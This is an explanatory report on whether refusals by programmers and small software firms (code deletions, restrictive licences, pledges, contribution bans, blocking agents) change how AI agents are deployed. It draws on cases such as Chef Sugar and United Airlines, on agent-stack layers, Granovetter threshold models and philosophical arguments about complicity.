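# Can refusals by individual developers and small vendors shape how AI agents are deployed?

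## What counts as a refusal, and where small developers sit in an AI agent

In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo deleted Chef Sugar, a free add-on he had written for the server-management software Chef, because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a product that contained his code. Days later, Vice reported, the company behind Chef said it would not renew its contracts with ICE and with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) when they expired over the next year.

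Programmers and small software companies have refused to support software they object to by leaving features out of products, restricting licences, signing pledges, protesting at work or keeping AI tools out of their projects. The question is whether these refusals change how other people use the software, and what they imply for AI agents.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Deployment means putting a system to real use, which includes deciding who runs it, for what purpose, and with what permissions and limits. Agents are now an ordinary consumer product. Dots, assistants that take on continuing tasks across a person's apps, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

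Whether a refusal succeeds depends partly on why the person refused. Vargo told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that he "could not be complicit" in what ICE was doing. By that standard he succeeded when he deleted the code, whatever ICE did next. Showing that a refusal has leverage, the power to change what someone else does, requires separate evidence.

### Six forms of refusal

A refusal, as the word is used from here on, is a public decision not to build, supply, permit or admit something that one could have built, supplied, permitted or admitted. A company without the engineers to build an agent is not refusing to build one. The forms differ in what the refuser withholds:

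- A feature. A vendor leaves a contested function out of its own product, as when a browser maker ships no built-in agent. This is product abstention.
- Permission. The author goes on publishing the code or the AI model, but under a licence with a use restriction, a clause that forbids stated purposes such as surveillance.
- Code already published. The author takes down something that other people rely on, as Vargo did.
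- Labour. Employees protest, turn down an assignment or resign. McKinsey, the consulting firm, said in July 2018 that it would stop working for ICE after unrest among its staff and alumni, as Sludge (2019) recounted.
- A future act. The signatories of a pledge promise never to build or work on something, often before anyone has asked them to.
- Access. The owner of a website or a software project turns agents, or the work they produce, away. An open-source project's rule against accepting such work is a contribution ban.

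Some of these refusals take effect without anyone else's cooperation. A vendor that rejects a feature can ship its product without it. A use restriction, by contrast, needs users to obey it or a court to enforce it, and a pledge works if the signatories keep their word years later, perhaps at another employer. A worker protest works if the employer would find the workers hard to replace. Closing a website to agents requires being able to tell an agent from a person.

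Real cases mix forms of refusal, so it is hard to tell which one caused the outcome. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, credited the decision on ICE to "deep introspection and dialog within Chef", so objections from inside the company may have mattered as much as the missing code.

### Open source, forks and permissive licences

Much of this software is open source. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share it for any purpose. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little more than that users keep the copyright notice. A company may build permissively licensed code into a closed commercial product without paying or telling the developer.

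Maintainers decide what goes into a project's official version. Anyone who disagrees with them can start a fork, an independent copy that other people continue. That right limits what a maintainer can withhold. An author can stop publishing but cannot recall the copies that others hold, and those copies remain lawful to use. Chef restored its service with older versions of Vargo's code, according to The Seattle Globalist's *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code*.

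Replaceability is how quickly and cheaply others can supply what the refuser withholds, and it is high by design for open-source code. When someone forks a project, though, the original maintainers keep its name, its accounts on the sites where users download it, and usually most of the people who know how the code works.

### The layers of a deployed agent

An agent in use consists of at least six layers, and the same party seldom controls them all. The most detailed survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Its selection leans towards large firms. An agent qualified if it had heavy search traffic or at least 20,000 stars on GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain industry bodies or safety commitments. The Index also excludes agents built for a single field. Small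 developers therefore have a larger share of the agent economy than its counts suggest.

The bottom layer is the model, which interprets the situation and proposes the next action. Individuals and small vendors control almost none of this layer. Staufer and colleagues found that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers used their own models; most of the other agents depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Even if a large laboratory withheld its model from some use, that use might continue with another model. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as more competitive than ever. A small company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it cannot control who else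 runs it.

The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action the model returns, adds the result to the record, and repeats until the task is finished or a person has to approve something. In the Index, 23 of the 30 agents were entirely closed, and seven had an open-source harness or framework. Some of those seven came from very large companies (Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex) and others from much smaller ones such as Browser Use and n8n.

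Individuals have had their most visible success at this layer. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that lets people direct an agent by message through Telegram, WhatsApp or Discord, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) reports that it began as a side project in which Vincent Koc joined Peter Steinberger as a core maintainer, and that a foundation now backs it, with Koc as chief architect. Its maintainers can choose defaults that many users will never change, but if they left out something users badly wanted, somebody could fork the project and add it.

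Tools and connectors link the harness to outside services. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and which 20 of the 30 indexed agents supported. Under MCP, a connector is an MCP server, a small program that offers a set of tools, such as one that looks up a calendar. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes how an agent uses these tools. The application that houses the agent connects to MCP servers and puts the names and descriptions of their tools in the model's context. When a user makes a request, the model picks a tool and the application sends the call to the right server. The server does the work and returns a result, which the model uses to write its answer or decide its next step.

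Small developers account for most of the servers in this layer. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) put the total at more than ten thousand public servers and found that most came from independent developers or research teams. Later counts are higher. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reported 45,340 entries in Baidu's directory, 30,136 in one from the Canadian firm Sitka Labs, and 17,858 in MCP.so, whose operator is identified only as "idoubi". The directories presumably overlap a good deal, since many point to the same code on GitHub.

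The number of small developers is a poor guide to their leverage. A typical connector wraps someone else's service, and the owner of that service can issue an official connector at any time. Staufer and colleagues noted that agent vendors often promote their own proprietary connectors over open ones. Anyone can also write a substitute without permission, because the specification is public. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that developers may even do without the standard programming libraries.

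The next layer is the systems the agent acts on, such as shops, banks, airlines and code repositories. Control is widely spread because each owner sets the rules for its own system, and the owner may be a bank or two volunteers who maintain a software library. Owners can enforce their rules only as well as they can detect agents, and their means of detection were weak at the end of 2025. Seven of the 30 indexed agents published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

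Agents reach their users through browsers, operating systems, app stores and messaging apps. A few very large companies own the most important of these distribution channels. Mark Zuckerberg has promoted Muse, Meta's free consumer agent, as a peer of Instagram and WhatsApp, and plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Small browser makers have their own channel and can keep agents out of it, but only for the people who use their browsers. OpenClaw's maintainers rely on channels owned by the messaging companies.

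The last layer is the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the agent and decides what it may access or change. Many small businesses are deployers, but each decides only for itself, and they often share the role with a supplier. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lets its customers build agents from templates. The customer decides which actions need a person's approval, while HubSpot's platform automatically selects the model, only from OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither side fully controls or can see into.

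### One booking, followed through the layers

A flight-booking trial shows how the layers work together on an ordinary task. On 12 November 2026, four companies announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026). The trial was a demonstration, with no date for a public launch.

Booked AI supplied the agent, which fetched live fares from a large airline that the companies did not name. The fares came through a platform run by Travelport, a firm that connects airlines with travel sellers. The traveller checked the flight and approved the price in a chat window. Mastercard's system then issued a payment token, which stood in for the card number. The number itself stayed in a vault belonging to another company, Basis Theory, and the agent never received it. Mastercard also tied the traveller's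 approval to the transaction, so a purchase that didn't match it would have failed. After the payment cleared, Travelport's and the airline's systems made the reservation and issued the ticket.

Any of these companies could have refused, but the results would have been very different. Other startups build travel agents, and other firms store card numbers. Travelport and Mastercard are harder to replace, though both have large rivals. Only the airline can sell a seat on its own aircraft. Nambi Palanivelu, an executive at the consulting firm Cognizant, made the related point, in a video series that Cognizant sponsors, that the AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit" (Mills, 2026, *Seeking Value*).

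United Airlines said on 11 November that it was barring unauthorised third-party agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing their accounts. It cited the danger of sharing account credentials and federal rules that require travellers to confirm in person what is in their luggage. The ban extends to travel agencies and aggregators as well as United's own website and app, according to the statement in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). The refusal is conditional, because United's terms allow agents that have written permission. The terms also leave its public pages open to search engines, as Southern (2026) explained in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*.

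United is not a small vendor, but its case is useful as an upper bound because it holds something nobody else can supply. A guesthouse that copied United's terms would probably only lose the booking. If it sells rooms through Booking.com, it may receive agent bookings anyway, since Booking.com launched its own agent, Lola, in September (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Small developers fill many roles in the agent economy, but others could fill most of them too. The exceptions are mostly the developers' own projects and websites.

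### A ladder of outcomes

To compare cases as unlike as a deleted add-on and an airline's terms of use, it helps to have one scale. It has four rungs, in order of how far the effect travels from the refuser:

1. Only the refuser's own product, project or working life changes.
2. The target changes its conduct. The target is whoever the refuser wanted to influence, such as an employer, a customer or the developer of an agent.
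3. The contested use shrinks or changes across the field, including at companies that nobody confronted.
4. A lasting rule or norm results, for example a law, a technical standard or a default that most vendors adopt.

A refusal can skip rungs, since a campaign may fail with its target and still end in a law. It can also land between rungs. McKinsey reached the second rung on ICE, but it kept working for CBP and signed a new contract with that agency on 28 September 2018, less than three months after its announcement. Counting only the announcement would overstate what the staff had won.

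Two tests apply on every rung. The first is how long the change lasted, counted from the day conduct actually changed. Chef promised to serve out its existing contracts, so nothing had to change for ICE until those contracts expired, up to a year after the news coverage.

The other test is whether the change would have happened anyway. This is harder to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without the refusal. The best available evidence is whether similar companies that faced no refusal made the same move, and whether the target had another reason to make it, such as a contract near its end, a new law or a cost it wanted to cut. United's ban shows how hard it can be to separate motives. The airline cited security and federal rules, while the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt pointed to the cost of serving flight searches to bots and to United's wish to avoid another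 powerful intermediary between itself and its passengers. If airlines in general close their sites to agents over the coming year, those commercial reasons may be enough to explain it.

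## The case that refusals shape deployment

People who defend refusals tend to believe both that developers share responsibility for what others do with their work and that withholding the work changes what others do.

Coraline Ada Ehmke (2020), in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source*, argues mainly for responsibility. Ehmke, a programmer, wrote the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to violate human rights. She adapts a parable from the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley, in which a rich stranger offers a locksmith a fortune to open a safe, and the locksmith doesn't know whose it is. He is uneasy, but he takes the job because he is poor and tells himself that otherwise the stranger will "just go to another locksmith", the second-best one. Soon afterwards he reads that someone has stolen secret military plans, and the stranger declares himself master of all nations.

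Ehmke concludes that programmers have "a moral imperative to prevent our work from being used to harm others". But refusing to do the work prevents harm only if the person refusing has leverage. Ehmke doesn't say whether the second-best locksmith in her story could have cracked the safe. If he could, a refusal would have delayed the harm by only a few days.

Ehmke's *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* treats "someone else will do it" as an excuse. She takes it from a 2022 study in which David Widder and colleagues asked developers of open-source deepfake software how they justified their work. The developers also cited the freedom to run code for any purpose, the openness of the code, and the idea that technology is just a hammer. Even if "someone else will do it" is a poor excuse, it may still be a correct prediction.

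### Why an employer might have to listen

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) gives the fullest account of why refusals might work. It reviews six years of open letters, boycotts and protests by people who work on AI. In one case, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

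Belfield explains these successes partly by the workers' bargaining power. In labour economics, this depends on how much one side can make the other lose if talks break down, and how well it can bear its own losses. AI workers had a lot of it in 2020. Their employers' products needed constant maintenance, so a company could not rely on existing stock if staff refused to work. Many of the companies also sold to the public, which made them sensitive to bad publicity. Google, for example, was more exposed to it than Palantir, which had a few large clients. Most importantly, replacements were scarce. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had quit a company over products they thought might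 harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

Other conditions favoured the employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly even after they left.

In an appendix, Belfield separately argues that AI researchers had a veto over work on autonomous weapons. Most were not building such weapons, and changing that required the consent of the government, company managers and the staff. Managers and officials seem to have thought they were the only parties to the negotiation. If this is right, refusal is strongest before a use begins, because refusing then keeps things as they are. Agents are already in wide use, so anyone who objects to them now has to reverse an existing practice.

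Belfield expected the supply of talent to grow, and he warned that newcomers might not share the culture of a community that had attended the same small conferences for years. Companies might also need less skilled people as they moved from research to implementation. He did not consider replacement by AI systems. Even so, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relied on his explanation.

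Events in 2026 weakened the argument. In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter urging the company to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, as a former employee recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. These researchers were the kind of scarce workers Belfield had in mind, and the maintainer of one of the many thousands of MCP servers has far less bargaining power.

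### What a developer of agents might refuse

Ehmke and Belfield were writing before today's agents existed. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take up agents directly. The four authors work at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, and they rank systems by how much control people hand over:

1. In a simple processor, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
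2. In a router, the model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. With tool calls, people decide which functions exist, and the model picks one and supplies its inputs.
4. In a multi-step agent, the model also decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can open security holes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow with autonomy. They found that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, grow too, but saw no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported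 more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the mistake was discovered only because people checked one warning system against another.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence. They add that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change or hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such systems too.

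The boundary of the fifth level is less clear than the numbering suggests. Coding agents such as Codex routinely write and run new code, which puts them at that level of the scale. Elsewhere, however, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to a sealed-off environment might not qualify. A maintainer could therefore refuse something narrower than agents in general, such as shipping a mode that runs code without confinement or approval.

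Developers already make decisions of this kind. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agentic products, found that the industry's efforts to make products more agentic create new risks, which developers then try to reduce by making the products less agentic. Most of this is private, ordinary design work and does not meet this report's definition of a refusal, but it does show that developers have some discretion.

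Mitchell and colleagues recommend shared definitions of the levels, better ways for humans to control agents, and new verification methods. They don't claim that individual developers could stop fully autonomous agents by refusing to build them. One has to look for that claim among people who have refused something.

Yarn Spinner, a small company whose tools help game developers write dialogue, is a recent example. In January 2026 it published *Why We Don't Use AI*, which rules out generative AI features in its product, code generation tools in its own work, and contributions it knows contain generated material. The company's main complaint is that AI companies sell tools for firing people. Its developers have doctorates and have written books on machine learning, and they think they could probably build an ethical tool themselves. But most of their customers could not, and those who copied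 the technique would end up paying the companies Yarn Spinner objects to. "We don't want to normalise it, so we have to not use it," they wrote. They will not bar customers who use AI.

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, a small supplier of encrypted messaging, called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). Encryption protects a message in transit, but an agent built into the operating system can read it on the device before encryption or after decryption, which makes the encryption irrelevant to the user's privacy. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she warned at Davos in January 2026 that agents were "perilous" for secure apps, and she wrote in The Economist that the makers of operating systems were "hollowing out" the privacy that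 Signal can promise its users. Signal can leave an agent out of its own app, but Microsoft, Apple and Google control the operating systems, so Whittaker has to persuade them or find somebody who can compel them.

### The premises, and two versions of the argument

Put together, these writers and refusers suggest an argument with four premises:

- Deployers depend on the refuser's work.
- Replacing that work costs them time, money or reputation.
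- A visible refusal lowers the cost of the next one.
- Enough refusals change what the deployer chooses to do.

All four are empirical, and any one could be false while the others are true. Ehmke's claim about responsibility is moral, so no deployment record could confirm or refute it. Mitchell and colleagues make the empirical claim that risk rises with autonomy, but they also judge which risks are acceptable.

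The Chef case meets only one of the first two premises. According to Ehmke, software builds began to fail around the world when Vargo withdrew his code, so the dependence was real. But Chef recovered by restoring older copies, so the code was easy to replace.

In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI stated the third premise almost outright in an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its AI (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their demand that the companies keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy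 only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

The same dispute gives less support to the fourth premise. The Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows the use Anthropic had refused, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. Even a very large supplier's refusal was not enough when another supplier was willing to agree.

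The argument so far assumes that the refusal itself stops or alters the use. If so, its effect depends on how badly the deployer needs the work and how long the work takes to replace. The effect should appear at once, as when a maintainer removes a dangerous default or a browser maker such as Vivaldi leaves out a contested feature, and fade as people find substitutes. The test is whether the use was still going on a month or a year later.

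In the indirect version, the refusal prompts someone stronger to act, such as a large customer, a court, a legislature, a union or a platform. It can work even if the refuser is easy to replace, as long as it attracts attention or gives others an argument. Mike Nolan, who helped develop a later version of the Hippocratic License, described it in a press release from the Organization for Ethical Source as a "symbol and tool for workers" to make demands of their employers. On this view, a licence might be useful even if nobody ever took it to court. Whittaker's campaign also depends on the indirect version. Chef fits it better than the direct version, because the code was back quickly but the company still gave up its contracts after an argument among its own staff.

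Refusals by small developers more plausibly shape deployment indirectly, by influencing large customers, courts or legislatures, but this effect is much harder to check than a direct one. Legislators and large customers usually have several reasons for what they do, and a refusal two years earlier may not be one of them. Supporters can also explain away any failure by saying the effect has yet to arrive. A fair test would require a named buyer, court or legislature that acted, and some sign that the refusal influenced it.

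### How one refusal leads to another

The third premise has a well-known mathematical form. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes people choosing between two actions when the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks.

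Suppose each of 100 developers will refuse once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The developer with threshold 0 refuses first, which leads the developer with threshold 1 to refuse. Those two refusals lead the developer with threshold 2 to refuse, and the chain continues until all 100 have refused.

If one developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first developer still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second. Two developers are waiting for two others to refuse first, and everyone else is waiting for more. The total falls from 100 refusals to one, although the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

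Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. Once k people have refused, N(k) people are willing to refuse, so the process stops as soon as N(k) equals k. In the original group, N(k) is always k + 1, so one more person is always ready. After the change, N(1) is 1 and the chain ends after one refusal. If the gap is higher up, more people refuse before the chain stops. For example, if the developer with threshold 50 had moved to 51 instead, the chain would have stopped at 50 refusals. Changing one person's threshold can also repair the chain. In the broken group, persuading the most reluctant developer, whose threshold is 99, to act after a single refusal would bring in everyone.

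This makes the effect of a refusal very hard to predict. The two groups of developers could look almost identical in a survey, even though a single differing answer decided the outcome. If nobody follows a refusal, that is only weak evidence that nobody sympathised. A refusal that starts a movement may succeed because two or three people happened to be ready. Ehmke's history of ethical source seems to describe such a chain. A tweet about Chef's contract prompted Vargo's deletion, which led Ehmke to publish a licence two days after the tweet. Within months she had a working group of more than a hundred people. The chains that succeeded don't show how many others stopped at the first person.

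Organisers can still try to make speaking out early less risky. Belfield mentions offers of legal or financial support from worker groups. An open letter has a similar effect because it lets many people speak out together and no one has to be second.

Real groups differ from the model in several ways. Granovetter noted that friends' actions may count for more than strangers', so ten refusals inside one company could have more influence there than a hundred elsewhere. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) points out that researchers often don't explain where the thresholds come from, and that under commonly assumed distributions the model usually predicts that either nobody acts or everybody does. In its revised version, people respond to their neighbours in a network, and some can act while others don't. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's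 Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) identifies some shapes of threshold distribution for which a single instigator cannot start a large movement. But *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) shows that a small disturbance can still spread through a group of ordinary size, even where the model predicts failure on average, if the group's members happen to have unusually favourable thresholds.

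People also adopt AI tools once the number of others using them reaches some threshold, which is roughly what Yarn Spinner means by normalising them. The company complains of hearing that "everyone is using it", and each studio that abstains makes that a little less true. But a refusal slows adoption most when it comes early, and by 2026 most people who were waiting for a few others to adopt AI had already seen them do it.

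Most importantly, the model includes the number of refusers but not the deployer's response. Even if all 100 developers refused, a company that needed only five could hire others elsewhere.

### A small chance of a large effect

Even a developer who expects to change nothing may have a reason to refuse if refusing has a small chance of a large effect. Philosophers have developed this argument mostly through the example of buying chicken. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, asks whether it is wrong to buy a factory-farmed chicken when one purchase seems not to change how many the shop orders. He replies that the shop must adjust its orders at some point. Suppose every Tth purchase triggers an order for another T chickens. A buyer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in T chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying is 1/T × T, or one chicken, whatever the value of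 T.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross illustrated the idea with hypothetical figures. If the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each had been eating 25 a year, one person's decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year. The expected effect is 25 chickens a year, the same number that person had been eating.

The argument needs an extra assumption when applied to software. Chicken orders rise and fall in repeated batches, whereas a company usually drops a contested use once or not at all. Suppose a use harms 50,000 people and the company would drop it after 1,000 refusals. A developer's refusal is decisive only if exactly 999 others refuse. If every number of other refusers from 0 to 1,999 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 2,000, and the expected benefit of refusing is 25 people spared. Most people would think that worth some trouble,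 but the estimate assumes that 999 other refusers are as likely as nine.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes this step with the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and discards the rest. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one extra purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, the buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being customer number 18,001. The real chance is far smaller, about 1 in 80 billion if sales followed a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. Richard's surplus stock acts as a buffer, so one customer's choice would almost never change how many shirts he prints.

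Budolfson thinks buffers also weaken the charge of complicity. A purchase that makes no difference to a company's revenue does not benefit the company, so the buyer less clearly supports what the company does. A programmer might make the same argument about code that a deployer could replace in an afternoon. Ehmke would presumably reject this argument, since she holds developers responsible for how their work is used, whether or not someone else could have supplied it.

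Software deployers have buffers against refusals, including old copies of code, second suppliers and a pool of applicants for every job. They can also create buffers on purpose. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's May 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, which bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it because of boycott pressure. Hundreds of workers have signed letters and demonstrated against the contract, and the conflict was still unresolved in 2024. In a footnote, Budolfson imagined factory farmers doing something similar by deliberately increasing waste so that no single customer's choice can matter.

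His objection is strongest when many people act independently and silently, as Richard's customers do. But refusers announce their decisions hoping to persuade others, so one refusal may lead to several more, although Granovetter's arithmetic shows that it may not. Some groups are also too small to have much of a buffer. When two volunteers maintain a library, each is half the workforce. The objection also relies on knowing that the tipping point is far away. A developer may have good reason to think it is close, because managers are already divided or, as at Chef, a contract is about to expire. The chance of being decisive can then be much higher than one in n.

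## The case that refusals change little

The most common objection to a refusal is that someone else will do the work. Other sceptics argue that developers should not restrict how people use their software, and could not enforce such restrictions anyway. Still others think objectors achieve more by staying inside a company or project than by leaving. These arguments rest on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

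### Someone else will do it

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, described a scientist who takes a job in a chemical and biological weapons programme. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do the job if he doesn't. Glover observed that if this excuse is sound, hardly any job is too wicked to take, since somebody will always accept even work as a hired killer.

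Most people reject the excuse for that reason. But Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute. The argument depends on the assumptions that the work will go ahead without the refuser, that the substitute will do at least as much harm, and that the refusal has no other effects that matter. If these are all true, refusing prevents no harm. The conclusion that the scientist may as well take the job also requires assuming that only consequences matter.

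*Against Utilitarianism*, abridged from a critique Bernard Williams published in 1973, describes a case in which refusing seems to make things worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife having to work is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. If George declines, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

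A simple formula covers both cases:

effect of refusing = (chance of not being replaced × harm avoided) + (chance of being replaced × difference between you and the replacement)

Refusing the work reduces expected harm by H − pR, where H is the harm you would do, p is the chance that someone replaces you, and R is the harm the replacement would do. For George, p is 1 and R is larger than H, so his refusal increases the harm.

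Suppose a letting agency asks a freelance developer to build an agent that screens rental applications and rejects people on its own. With the safeguards she would add, the agent would wrongly reject 100 people a year. The table shows how many people she would spare from wrongful rejection each year by refusing, for two probabilities that the agency replaces her and three possible replacements.

| Wrongful rejections a year under the replacement | 50% chance of replacement | 90% chance of replacement |
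|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 28 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 120 | 40 | −8 |

The more certain people are that someone else will do the work they refuse, the more reason they have to ask who that would be. If the chance of replacement is 50%, refusing reduces expected harm unless the replacement would do more than twice as much harm. If the chance is 90%, a replacement who would do about 11% more harm is enough to cancel the benefit.

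The table assumes that the replacement starts at once. If the agency needed three months to find the careless developer in the bottom row, that developer's agent would wrongly reject 90 people in the first year instead of 120. At a 90% chance of replacement, refusing would then spare 19 people that year, whereas the table shows eight more people wrongly rejected. Over five years, though, refusing would still lead to 13 more wrongful rejections, because the worse agent's extra errors would outweigh the benefit of the delay. Delay matters most when the agent is needed only briefly, as with software for a single election campaign.

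The best factual reply to the argument is that replacements are rarely instant or identical, though how far they fall short varies a good deal. Chef needed only older copies of Vargo's code, and the Pentagon could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI. A small project that loses the one person who understands it may wait much longer for a replacement.

Glover's own reply is that the formula omits some effects of refusing. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the rival who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Candidates who failed to get the job would have no such influence, because they would only complain about the shortage of posts. A scientist who has refused can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

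These side effects depend heavily on who refuses. Glover thought a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might matter enormously, but he conceded that for an obscure scientist with a large family and little hope of other work, the side effects might not outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Williams, who disagreed with Glover about much else, was just as doubtful about George. In the longer extract that Warburton (2005) reprinted in *Philosophy*, Williams says that an act sets a precedent only if it is public enough and the person has the right standing. George is not in such a position, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. An unknown maintainer who publishes a refusal meets the first condition but may not meet the second.

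Glover did not think it helped to answer "someone else will do it" with the common reply, "What if everyone reasoned that way?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that the question has to describe the situation fully: what if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it? That question usually gets the same answer as the question about one scientist.

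Glover had more success against the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100. No bandit causes a loss that any villager would notice, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer who supplies one of a hundred data sources to an intrusive agent does a share of the damage, and withdrawing the source reduces that damage a little, unless someone else supplies the same data.

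### Integrity without leverage

Another reply is that George may refuse whether or not it changes anything. Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. He wrote that it removes "the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do. Williams thought that if George counts his horror of chemical weapons as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, he loses touch with his moral convictions and, in the most literal sense, loses his integrity.

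Glover called a similar view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that other people will probably suffer so that the refuser can avoid doing wrong himself. He also thought people confuse judging a person with judging an act. We can admire someone who could not bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he made the wrong decision.

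But he conceded that Solzhenitsyn's defiance had been worth the risk even if judged only by its consequences. "Acts of moral independence", he wrote, make for a climate in which social pressure is weaker and people revere the powerful less. This is the indirect case for refusals, and the benefit is just as hard to measure.

The appeal to integrity may justify Vargo or Yarn Spinner completely, but it leaves the sceptics' factual claim unanswered.

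### The freedom to run the program

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012) that licences banning particular uses would achieve little and could wreck the free software community. He holds that users deserve four freedoms. The first, freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose.

Stallman's practical argument starts with enforcement. Licences are enforced through the courts, which belong to the state, so a state that wanted to torture people would ignore a clause forbidding the use of a program for torture. American courts have dismissed lawsuits by torture victims on grounds of national security, and he expected them to treat a software author no better. He thought businesses with powerful lobbies could escape such clauses too. A clause banning fraud would be superfluous wherever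 fraud is already a crime.

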